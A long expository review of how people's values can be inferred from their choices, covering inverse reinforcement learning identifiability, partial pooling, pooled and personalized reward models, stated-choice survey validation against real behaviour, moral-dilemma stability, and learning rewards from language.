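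Language models of job histories use the same kind of data as Keane and Wolpin. Vafa and colleagues (2022) trained a model called CAREER on 24 million job histories from online résumés, then adjusted it to smaller surveys, including the one behind Keane and Wolpin's sample. It predicted people's next occupations more accurately than standard economic models fitted to the surveys alone. Du and colleagues (2024), in *LABOR-LLM*, wrote each person's history out as text and trained versions of Llama 2, a general language model, to continue it. These versions predicted the next occupation more accurately than CAREER did. Both models cover hundreds of occupations, compared with Keane and Wolpin's three kinds of work, so they could distinguish a nurse from an accountant, but they don't estimate what either person gets from the job.

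### Why a forecast is not a preference

A prediction can use anything that tends to go with a choice, whether or not the person cares about it. A mother's education helps predict whether her son will go to college, even though it isn't his reason for going. Her education may be related to his skills, his family's income or what his friends are doing. A model that predicts his decision perfectly from such clues could still leave open whether he wanted to go, felt obliged to, or saw no alternative.

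Good predictions contain some information about values if people follow the softmax rule. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that an observer can use the logarithm of each choice's probability as a substitute for its reward. If the nurse stays with 73% probability, the substitute reward is −0.31 for staying and −1.31 for leaving, so staying is 1 unit better. With these substitutes, the observer can correctly calculate how much better one way of behaving would be for her than another, even over many years, without finding her true rewards.

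This works only while her circumstances follow the same rules as before, so it would fail if a new train line made it easy to visit her parents from the city. The substitute rewards would also count any fear of change as a reason for staying.

The resulting error could be large, as the example of women born in 1935 shows. A model trained on their lives would correctly learn that married women in this group were much less likely to have jobs than married women born in 1975. Someone who read its forecasts as preferences would conclude that many of these women wanted to stay at home, and might advise their daughters to do the same. In Eckstein and colleagues' model, the daughters have the same preferences as their mothers but choose differently because they have better wages, more control over when to have children, and other opportunities their mothers lacked.

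## When one person's choices can stand in for another's

To compare mothers with daughters, Eckstein and colleagues had to assume that both generations wanted the same things. Any observer who fills the gaps in one person's record with other people's choices has to assume something similar. The strongest version of this assumption is that everyone has the same reward function and chooses differently only because their circumstances or patience differ. A weaker version is that people's values differ, but in a pattern the observer can learn from the group. In both cases, the observer also has to know what options each person had and where each was likely to lead.

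### Two people with the same values

Even unlimited choices by one person leave her reward function undetermined, because the observer can pick any number for v(s), the total value of being in each situation. Rolland and colleagues work out when a second person removes this freedom. Suppose both people follow the softmax rule with the same reward function, and the observer knows their discount factors and the odds that each of them faces. The observer can calculate the reward of any option from either person's choices, and the two results must be equal:

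$$\sigma\ln\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\beta_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')=\sigma\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\beta_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

Each option in each situation gives one such equation, and each situation has two unknowns, v₁(s) and v₂(s). A model with 50 situations and three options in each therefore has 150 equations and 100 unknowns, but some of the equations may follow from others. The number of independent equations is called the *rank*. The observer can recover the reward function, apart from an added constant, if and only if the rank is one less than the number of unknowns, which is 99 here. The rank can't reach 100 because adding the same amount to every reward never changes what people do.

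The observer could not use the medical student's choices alone to rule out an altered reward function that gives 1 unit more for her first year as a doctor and 0.95 less for the year of training before it. Suppose a second student has the same values but a discount factor of 0.90. During training she counts the added unit as 0.90, so the change would make finishing the course worth 0.05 units less to her. If the altered reward function were correct, she would drop out slightly more often than she does, so the observer can reject it. A second student with the same circumstances and a discount factor of 0.95 would not help, because the change would cancel out for her too.

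When two people differ only in patience, the rank condition depends on what their choices can affect. For any way of scoring situations that doesn't give them all the same score, there must be some situation in which one option leads to a higher average score than another.

Age fails this test, because people get a year older every year whatever they do. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of choosers can identify the reward function if some part of the situation changes entirely by itself. An observer could add 5 units of reward to every option at age 25 and nothing at age 60, and the predicted choices would stay the same, since no option lets anyone remain 25. Choices therefore can't show how much people enjoy being young. The same goes for the state of the economy, which most people's choices don't noticeably affect.

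An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues simulated choosers on a grid where a random wind pushed them around. After the observer had watched four choosers, each facing a different wind pattern, watching more revealed nothing new about the reward function, which remained unidentified. But the observer could already work out the best behaviour under other wind patterns. In general, such a prediction is safe if watching someone in the new circumstances would not further narrow down the reward function.

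Assuming a simpler reward function can also solve the problem. One simulation modelled firms deciding how much to invest while their productivity rose and fell on its own. Two firms supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. Once the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that the second chooser can be the same person in different circumstances, as long as her reward function stays the same. For the nurse, this could mean comparing her choices in the years before and after her husband changed jobs, provided that the change did not also alter what she cared about.

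### When the observer misjudges the circumstances

The theorem requires the observer to know how patient each person is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens without this knowledge. In one example, intensive care doctors with the same goal may take patients off a ventilator at different times because they give different weight to immediate changes. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, which represent patience, there may be no reward function that fits everyone's behaviour, and the observer can then detect the mistake. But there may also be exactly one reward function that fits, and it may be false. In the paper's experiments with three or more people, usually only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit.

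Misjudging people's options can do as much damage. Suppose σ = 1 and nurses in two towns all value moving to the city 1 unit more than staying. In the first town, everyone can move, and 73% do. In the second, half the nurses can't afford the deposit on a flat, so only about 37% move. An observer who thinks they all had a choice will conclude that nurses in the second town value staying about 0.55 units more than moving. Watching more nurses would make the observer more confident in this mistake. If a nurse who couldn't afford the deposit later inherited enough to pay it, a system that had learned from her neighbours would advise her to stay.

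If the observer knows who could afford to move, the difference between the towns is not a problem. But most records show only what people did, and even Camilleri's participants, who listed their options, may have left out some they never seriously considered.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that standard methods tend to assign higher rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best behaviour. They propose a way to learn from people who choose imperfectly, for instance because they lack skill or resources. The observer sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible, then discards every reward function under which the shortfall would exceed that limit. Each additional person can only shrink the remaining set. The method can succeed even if nobody in the group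 behaved nearly optimally, as long as their behaviour covered enough different situations.

Someone still has to supply those limits. If being unable to move was worse for a nurse than the observer's limits allowed, the method would rule out her true reward function. The researchers tested it on a simulated grid and on language models, so we don't know whether anyone could set sensible limits for real people's lives.

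### When people's values differ

*Partial pooling* estimates each person's values from a mix of her own choices and the population's, and gives her own choices more weight as their number grows. It doesn't assume that everyone wants the same things from marriage or work, an assumption most people would reject.

Suppose people differ in how much they value living near their families, and that these values have a variance of 1 around the population average. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each choice as a measurement of the person's value with a noise variance of 4. After n choices, the best estimate is

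$$\frac{n}{n+4}\times(\text{average of her own choices})+\frac{4}{n+4}\times(\text{population average})$$

The table shows the result for an unusual nurse whose choices put her, on average, 2 units above the rest of the population.

| Number of her choices | Weight on her own choices | Estimated distance above the population average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
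| 300 | 0.99 | 1.97 |

The observer can estimate her values almost exactly from 300 choices, but three choices make her look like a fairly typical person who likes her family somewhat more than most. An adviser relying on the estimate from three choices would give her roughly the same advice it gives everyone.

Partial pooling is still the sensible method for an observer who knows nothing else about her. After three choices, its average squared error across the population is 0.57. Using only the person's own choices gives an error of 1.33, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring them and assuming that everyone is average. But for people more than about 1.8 units from the average, roughly 7% of the population if values follow a normal distribution, using only their own three choices would give a smaller expected error than pooling.

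The estimate also depends on which population the observer compares her with. With three choices, the group average has a weight of 0.57. If the average for nurses is 1 unit higher than the average for all workers, comparing her with nurses instead of all workers raises the estimate by 0.57 units, even though her choices are the same.

A harder problem is finding out how much people differ. If everyone makes a decision only once and the total variance is 5, the observer can't tell whether 1 comes from differences between people and 4 from noise, or the reverse. A person's single choice should get a weight of 0.20 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. The observer can tell the two cases apart only by studying people who make similar choices repeatedly. The career models could estimate hidden types because the survey followed each man for years, but many people marry only once.

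*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies partial pooling to moral values. It uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The model gives each person a weight on each of 18 features, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light, and draws these weights from a normal distribution around the group's average. It also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who care more about saving infants usually care more about saving pregnant women, a judgment about one is evidence about the other, so the observer needs to see fewer of each person's choices.

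The researchers fitted the model to eight judgments from each person and tested it on five more. Its predictions improved as they increased the number of people from 4 to 128, even though the number of judgments per person stayed the same. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's judgments to learn about another. The partial pooling model also predicted better than a model with one set of weights for everyone, so eight judgments were enough to reveal some individual differences.

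Some people can list only about eight big decisions, and those decisions differ as evidence from answers to the dilemmas. The dilemmas all tested the same weights, and people answered them in seconds with nothing at stake for themselves. A person's marriage and her choice of career may depend on largely different values, so one may do little to predict the other.

Kim and colleagues also found that people took longer over dilemmas in which the model gave the two options similar values. Response time could therefore help show how strongly someone prefers one option to the other. The time a person takes over a life decision might be informative in the same way, although she may also be waiting for a job offer or for her partner to decide.

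### Differences that nobody recorded

Partial pooling requires the observer to know which choices belong to whom. But many reward models are trained on anonymous comparisons from a large group, as if one person had made them all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks options by *Borda count* if the data contain every pair of options equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

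Suppose 60 of 100 people rank staying in their home town first, moving to the city second and emigrating third. The other 40 rank the city first, emigrating second and staying third. Staying beats both other options by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The city loses to staying by 60 to 40 but beats emigrating by 100 to 0, so it wins 70% on average. The pooled model therefore gives the city the highest reward, although most people would rather stay. Without the comparisons involving emigrating, it would have given staying the highest reward.

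Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an AI assistant helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit by reading it, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Showing the information is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

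Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people differ in unrecorded ways, no algorithm can always identify the option with the highest average value from their comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooling people's choices is harmless if the unrecorded influences vary independently and in the same way for every option, but this is unlikely for life decisions. For example, a wish to have children soon may make a job near one's parents much more attractive but have little effect on the choice between two distant cities.

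They suggest estimating a spread of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in estimated value when the researchers used each kind of rating separately, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labels. An observer can learn from a drop like that that a group disagrees about emigrating, but not which side the nurse is on.

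People can also manipulate a pooled model by misreporting their preferences, since Borda count rewards some kinds of strategic voting. This is a concern for surveys but hardly for actual life decisions, where misreporting a preference would mean, for example, taking a job they wanted less.

### Group patterns that fail for individuals

A pattern across people can even be reversed within each person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

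Something similar could happen with values. Suppose ambitious nurses earn higher hourly pay and work more extra shifts than other nurses, but each nurse would work fewer extra shifts after a raise because she could afford more free time. An observer who only compared nurses with one another would see that higher pay goes with longer hours, and might wrongly conclude that nurses respond to a raise by working more.

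Fisher and colleagues looked for such differences in six samples of people who had repeatedly reported their moods or worn heart monitors. They compared how strongly two measures, such as fear and avoidance, were correlated within one person over time and across people at a given moment. For fear and avoidance, the correlation was 0.46 across people but averaged only 0.23 within them. The within-person correlation also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.23. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

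Across all nine pairs of measures, the correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much from person to person as they did when calculated across the group at different moments. The spread between individuals is better evidence of how much people differ than this ratio is, because each group figure is an average over much the same people and would vary little however different they were. In the sample that measured fear, with about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 if the reports were independent. The actual figure was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the influence of earlier reports on later ones. Simple averages agreed much better, with the average within people about the same as the average across them for 14 of the 15 measures.

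The study measured moods and heartbeats rather than choices, so it doesn't show how often the problem affects people's values. It does suggest which group results are safer to apply to individuals. An average, such as how much nurses value an hour of free time, may describe a typical nurse fairly well, but a relationship, such as how that value changes with pay, may not hold for any particular nurse. Fisher and colleagues recommend checking this by measuring the same people many times, but major life decisions are too rare for that.

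### Learning one person's tastes from a few comparisons

Companies that build chatbots face an easier version of the same problem. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and would like to adapt it to a new user after only a few such choices. One approach, which *LoRe* (2025) follows, is to learn a small number of basic reward functions from many users and describe each person as a weighted mix of them:

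$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u1}\,r_1(x,y)+w_{u2}\,r_2(x,y)+\dots+w_{uK}\,r_K(x,y)$$

Here x is the user's question, y is an answer, and the w's are the weights for user u. The basic functions are the same for everyone, so a new user has only K unknown weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that a few dozen comparisons are enough to adapt such a model to a new user. A system can use fewer if it picks the comparisons whose answers it is least able to predict from what it knows of the weights, as in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). It can also track its uncertainty by estimating a range of plausible weights for each user, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

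It is less clear how well these methods work for real people. The best existing reward models tested in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) were right about individual preferences 75.94% of the time. Many other tests use artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks. Two construct users who care about particular qualities of an answer, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. A method that describes people as weighted mixes should do well on users made by mixing reward models, whether or not real people are like that.

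Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested the approach on two collections of real people's choices. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then removed the personal part to see what it had contributed. In the collection with more choices per person (a median of 225), removing it changed prediction accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both collections, the model predicted people's choices about as well with another user's weights as with their own. For new users, fitting a personal part to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than treating those users as typical. With more comparisons the difference disappeared, but the personal part never improved accuracy.

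The method can find individual differences when they are large. On artificial users with strongly conflicting tastes, a person's own weights gave 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for one shared set. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in one of the real collections, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the real users may have had weaker preferences, or ones that the model could not represent.

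Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code stored the answers people had chosen as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When they corrected this, the method's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it started from. They report that correspondence with *LoRe*'s authors indicates that the error had affected the published results.

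One explanation for the failure to find personal tastes is that people want much the same things from a chatbot. They probably differ more over whether to marry or leave their home town, so each of those choices would reveal more about the person who made it. In the partial pooling example, if the variance between people were 4 instead of 1, three choices would get a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.43. But even the method that needed only a few dozen comparisons would require more choices than most people make in a lifetime about marriage, work and where to live.

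## Asking about choices people have not faced

Few people get dozens of real job offers that vary in pay and distance from home, but a survey can present that many imaginary ones in under an hour. Researchers call the answers *stated choices*. They can substitute for real decisions only if people apply the same values to imaginary options as to real ones, and several studies have tested this by comparing stated choices with real ones.

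### How answers become weights

A stated-choice experiment describes each option by a few features and varies them from question to question. In the real job market, high pay often comes with long hours, so an observer can't easily tell whether someone who takes such a job wants the money or doesn't mind the hours. In a survey, researchers can offer that person high pay with short hours and see what they choose.

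Suppose a survey shows the nurse pairs of hospital jobs that differ only in pay and in travel time to her parents, and asks for the percentage chance that she would take each one. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=w_{\text{pay}}(\text{pay}_A-\text{pay}_B)+w_{\text{travel}}(\text{travel}_A-\text{travel}_B)$$

In one pair, job A pays 10% more than job B and is equally far from her parents. She gives a 73% chance that she would take A, so 10% more pay is worth 1 unit to her. In another pair, job A pays 10% more but is two hours further from her parents, and she gives it 27%, which means A is worth 1 unit less than B. The two extra hours therefore lower a job's value to her by 2 units, so 10% more pay would make up for one extra hour. These weights imply a 73% chance that she would take a job that pays 30% more and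 is two hours further away. If she says 40% instead, the formula is wrong somewhere, perhaps because each extra 10% matters less to her than the one before.

A percentage gives the observer more information than a plain choice, which would show only which job she leaned towards. But if she rounds to the nearest 10%, an answer of 70% could mean that the jobs differ in value by anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1 units.

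A survey can also control some of what people believe about the options. For example, it can describe a career with long training and state that the later pay is certain, so that pessimism about the pay could not explain why a student refuses it. But people may not believe such statements. A nurse who reads that two hospitals differ only in pay may still suspect that the one paying more has trouble keeping its staff.

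### Job preferences before the first job

*Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender* (Wiswall and Zafar, 2018) used this method to measure what students wanted from their future jobs. According to a 2016 version of the article, 247 students at New York University each read 16 scenarios in May 2012. Every scenario offered three jobs, and the students gave the percentage chance that they would take each one at age 30. Half the scenarios varied pay, pay growth, weekly hours and the option to work part-time. The other half varied pay, the risk of being fired, the bonus and the proportion of men on the staff.

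The three percentages in a scenario add up to 100, so each scenario provides two independent comparisons, or 32 per student. This was enough for the researchers to estimate each student's weights separately, without partial pooling and its pull towards the average. They then converted the weights into money. If a student earns Y, gives a desirable feature a weight of w, and gives the logarithm of earnings a weight of w_pay, the amount she would give up each year to have that feature is

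$$Y\left(1-e^{-w/w_{\text{pay}}}\right)$$

For example, a student with a weight of 0.5 on the option of part-time work and 10 on log earnings would give up 4.9% of her pay for that option. The students in the study would give up 5.1% on average. Women would give up 7.3% and men 1.0%, though the figure for men was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On average, students would also give up 2.8% of their pay to reduce the yearly risk of being fired by one percentage point.

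Background characteristics explained at most 10% of the differences in what students would give up. Some of the rest must be estimation error, since 32 comparisons can't determine seven weights exactly. Even so, an observer would probably learn little about a student's job preferences from her background alone.

In January 2016, Wiswall and Zafar surveyed some of the students again and found 59 who were working. Their jobs tended to match their earlier answers. Students whose dislike of long hours was one standard deviation stronger worked about 4.1 fewer hours a week. The relationship had the expected direction for all six job features other than pay, and was statistically significant at the 10% level for four of them.

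The match was loose, though. Actual hours had a standard deviation of 14.8, so a difference of 4.1 hours implies a correlation of about 0.28. That would account for only about 8% of the variation in hours. Part of the reason may be that people can't always get the jobs they want, as Wiswall and Zafar point out. Their tastes may also have changed since college.

Another study asked students about whole occupations instead of separate features. *Ex Ante Returns and Occupational Choice* (Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues, 2020) used data on what Duke University undergraduates expected to earn in different occupations and how likely they thought they were to enter each one. According to a 2017 version, the students were all men, and the questions covered majors and occupations they had not chosen. Their answers were "highly informative" about their later earnings and occupations. A sizable share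 were willing to give up substantial earnings by not choosing the occupation they expected to pay them most.

These answers are better evidence that students can predict their careers than that they can report their values. A student who gives himself an 80% chance of becoming a doctor may love medicine, or he may expect to give in to his parents. Wiswall and Zafar's scenarios distinguish these possibilities better because they don't name an occupation, but that also means they can't measure a love of medicine.

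### Swiss votes on individual immigrants

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether particular immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted by secret ballot. Researchers therefore know almost exactly what information the voters had, which is rare for real decisions.

In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed descriptions of invented applicants to 1,979 Swiss citizens from these municipalities. The descriptions covered the same seven features as the leaflets, including country of origin, education and language skills. Each person saw one of five formats, which described applicants in a paragraph (a *vignette*) or in a table (a *conjoint* design), one at a time or in pairs. In one of the paired formats, people had to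 choose between the two applicants.

In the real votes, the rejection rate was 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar Dutch applicants. No other feature mattered nearly as much. The table compares the features' estimated effects in the survey with those in the real votes, and gives the share of people who accepted every applicant they saw.

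| Survey format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Pairs in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Same forced choice, separate university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

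The paired table reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but it showed no statistically detectable effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. The choice of participants also mattered, since the university sample of students and staff in Zurich showed no penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants.

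Even the paired table implied that voters would reject only about 21% of the real applicants, when they actually rejected 37%. A similar survey of the nurse might correctly estimate how she weighs pay against distance, yet greatly overestimate her chance of moving.

The comparison also covers only averages, because secret ballots leave no record of how each person voted. Some voters could have been harsher in the survey than at the ballot box and others more lenient, with the differences canceling out. More than half the people who saw the paired table accepted everyone, so their answers reveal almost nothing about how they weigh one feature against another. The researchers could still estimate the average effects from the other respondents, but learning how one of these people weighs the features would require asking her harder questions.

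### The same employers in a survey and in practice

A German study compared real and stated decisions by the same employers. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to companies advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the same companies, asking them to assess nearly identical applicants and this time telling them the applicants were invented. In all, 480 employers completed the survey, rating eight applicants each.

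Having a Turkish name reduced an applicant's chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in practice but made no detectable difference in the survey. Employers may not have wanted to admit to discrimination, but the survey was also wrong about applicants who had dropped out of university, a less sensitive subject. Compared with applicants who had only finished school, dropouts were 5 points less likely to get an invitation in the survey but 2.8 points more likely in practice, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

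Forster and Neugebauer found no better match among employers who took more time over the survey, were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers, or took part in both stages. The overall invitation rates were fairly close, at 54% in practice and 59% in the survey, although the survey included some less qualified applicants. So the German survey came close on how often employers said yes but not on their reasons, whereas the best Swiss format came close only on the reasons.

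One possible explanation, which Forster and Neugebauer offer as speculation, is that surveys may work better for decisions that demand little of the decision-maker. Inviting an applicant takes a company's time and money, whereas a Swiss voter only had to mark a ballot. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) cites a theory that intentions are a weaker guide to behaviour when people face high personal risk or have little control over what they do. If so, surveys about marriage or emigration would be less reliable. But hiring differs from these decisions in other ways, since recruiters choose on behalf of a company and most of those in the survey chose with colleagues.

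The employers' behaviour isn't necessarily the better guide to their values, either. A recruiter may sincerely believe that names should not matter and still give Turkish applicants less attention without noticing. She might want an assistant to follow her survey answers and correct her behaviour. Treating her hiring record as the truth about her values would be another normative assumption.

### Moral dilemmas, imagined and staged

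The Moral Machine, which supplied the data for Kim and colleagues' model, is a stated-choice experiment. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The imagined crashes vary the number, age, sex and other characteristics of those who would die. On average, people strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Researchers can't check these answers against behaviour, because hardly anyone has to choose whom a car will hit.

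Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) got around this problem in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* by staging a dilemma that participants believed was real. A machine was about to give five mice an electric shock, and participants could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Of the nearly 200 students who faced this decision, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of a separate group who only imagined it. People were about twice as likely to leave the five mice to be shocked when the situation was imaginary.

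The students had also answered standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and these answers did not predict who would press the button. This is limited evidence against stated choices, since someone who refuses to sacrifice a person may have no objection to shocking a mouse. But the difference between people and mice can't explain the gap between 84% and 66%, because both groups were deciding about mice.

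### The same question on another day

People can also answer the same hypothetical question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, but the researchers varied the order in which the patients and their features appeared to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time on average. Careless clicks probably explain little of this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

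Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, 6–20% of answers changed, with fewer changes when almost every feature favoured the same patient. They argue that the changes are not just noise, because they were more common when people found a pair difficult, used more features or took longer to decide.

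The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, since a softmax chooser with fixed values also switches more often when two options are close. With σ = 1, such a chooser would give the less usual answer 6% of the time if the gap in value were about 2.8 units, and 20% of the time if it were 1.4. Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence that something changed. They fitted a model to each person's 60 answers in each session, and the more time had passed between two sessions, the less the two models agreed. Constant noise would reduce agreement by the same amount however far apart the sessions were.

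Some participants came to rely on fewer features, which could mean that they had worked out their priorities or that they were bored. An adviser should follow the later answers if they had worked out their priorities, and perhaps the earlier ones if they were bored. It is hard to tell which was true from the choices alone.

These changes also limit how accurate a single long survey can be. Suppose a person's mood on a given day shifts all her answers by an amount with a variance of 1, and each answer has its own noise with a variance of 4. If she answers 30 questions in one sitting, their average has an error variance of about 1.13, and adding more questions that day cannot reduce it below 1. If she answers ten questions on each of three days, the error variance falls to about 0.47.

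### Imaginary offers and real moves

A nurse who picks the distant hospital in a survey doesn't have to tell her parents she is leaving. Levitt found that even people who seriously intend to make a change often don't go through with it. Surveys are likely to miss what holds them back, such as fear, second thoughts or a practical obstacle they hadn't imagined.

People may also know too little about an option to say what it is worth to them. The nurse has commuted and worked long shifts, so she can draw on experience when a survey varies travel time and hours. If Paul is right about parenthood, someone without children cannot compare life with and without children in this way. Asking that person forty questions would estimate their guess more precisely, but the guess could still be wrong. Experience does not guarantee accurate answers either, since the German recruiters answered inaccurately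 even though they were assessing the kind of applicant they dealt with at work.

Real decisions can correct a survey that gets the relative weights right but the overall level wrong, as in Switzerland. Suppose the hospital in the distant city pays a third more and is four hours further from the nurse's parents. Her survey weights make moving worth about 0.7 units less than staying, which implies a 33% chance that she will move. If only 10% of nurses who gave similar answers moved when they got such an offer, the observer can subtract another 1.5 units from the value of moving. For an offer of 60% more pay at the same distance, the corrected model predicts a 62% chance of moving instead of 88%.

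This requires real decisions from other nurses, but far fewer than the observer would need to estimate every weight from behaviour alone. It also assumes that the same correction applies to all the nurses. The observer still has to decide whether the 1.5 units reflect only a fear of change, or ties to home that the survey left out and that an adviser should count.

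## Written deliberation and advice

A survey about jobs covers only the features its designers thought of. If the nurse writes to her sister about the hospital's offer, she may bring up her husband's work, the rumoured staff cuts or her dislike of big cities without anyone asking. Her refusal shows that she preferred to stay, and the letter can also show what she weighed and why. But an observer can't simply copy her reasons into a reward function, because she had her sister in mind when she chose what to include and what to leave out.

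### From words to values

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a remark as one more choice. A person picks her words from all the things she could have said, and tends to pick words that lead to results she values. The softmax rule then gives the probability of each remark:

$$P(u\mid r)=\frac{e^{r(\psi(u))/\sigma}}{\sum_{u'}e^{r(\psi(u'))/\sigma}}$$

Here u is what she said, and the sum runs over everything she might have said. The *grounding function* ψ maps each utterance to the behaviour being requested, so r(ψ(u)) is the total reward of that behaviour. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer her reward function from what she said.

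What the nurse doesn't say is also evidence of what she wants. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but anyone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, if the nurse asks a recruiter not to send her jobs more than two hours from her parents, a recruiter who sends her no jobs at all has misunderstood her.

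A letter to a sister usually doesn't ask for anything, so the observer needs a broader model of what a person with given values would write to a given reader. Suppose the nurse is equally likely to have stayed for her parents or because she dislikes cities. Writing to a friend, she would mention her parents with 90% probability if she stayed for them and 30% if she dislikes cities. If she does mention them, the probability that she stayed for them rises to 75%. In a letter to her mother, who would be hurt by the omission, the figures might be 95% and 80%, and mentioning her parents would raise that probability only to 54%.

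The observer can combine the letter with the refusal by multiplying their probabilities under each reward function. This assumes the letter and the refusal are independent once we know what she values, which is false if she wrote the letter to defend a decision she had already made. A letter written the week before the decision is more reliable evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

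### What a ranking is worth

Suppose the nurse's letter ranks family, pay and the work itself by importance. Three considerations have six possible orders. If all six were equally likely beforehand, a truthful ranking gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, while a choice between two options gives at most one bit.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that she wrote the three down in random order. Her ranking is then correct with probability 0.7 + 0.3/6, or 0.75, and each of the other five orders has a probability of 0.05. About 1.4 bits of uncertainty remain, so the ranking has given the observer only about 1.2 bits. The doubt about her sincerity removes more than half the information, but the ranking still gives more than the 0.66 bits that ten choices gave on average in the earlier example.

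People probably don't rank their values at random very often. They are more likely to give the order that sounds best. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the nurse will write "family, the work, pay" whatever she thinks. An observer who knows this gains 1.6 bits on average from her answer. If she gives any other order, such as one that puts pay first, she must mean it, and the observer gains the full 2.6 bits. If she gives the respectable order, there is only a 40% chance that she means it, and the observer gains about 0.2 bits.

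Even a truthful ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another. Someone who puts family ahead of pay might give up 1% of her salary, or half of it, to live near her parents. The observer would still need some of her real or hypothetical choices to find out how much she would give up.

### Learning from what people say

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that try to learn what someone values from ordinary chat messages. The researchers first studied pairs of people, a learner and a teacher. The learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without knowing which were valuable. The teacher could see the values and sent messages after each of ten rounds. Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had done in 63% of rounds, described what was valuable in 34%, and said what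 the learner should have done in only 6%.

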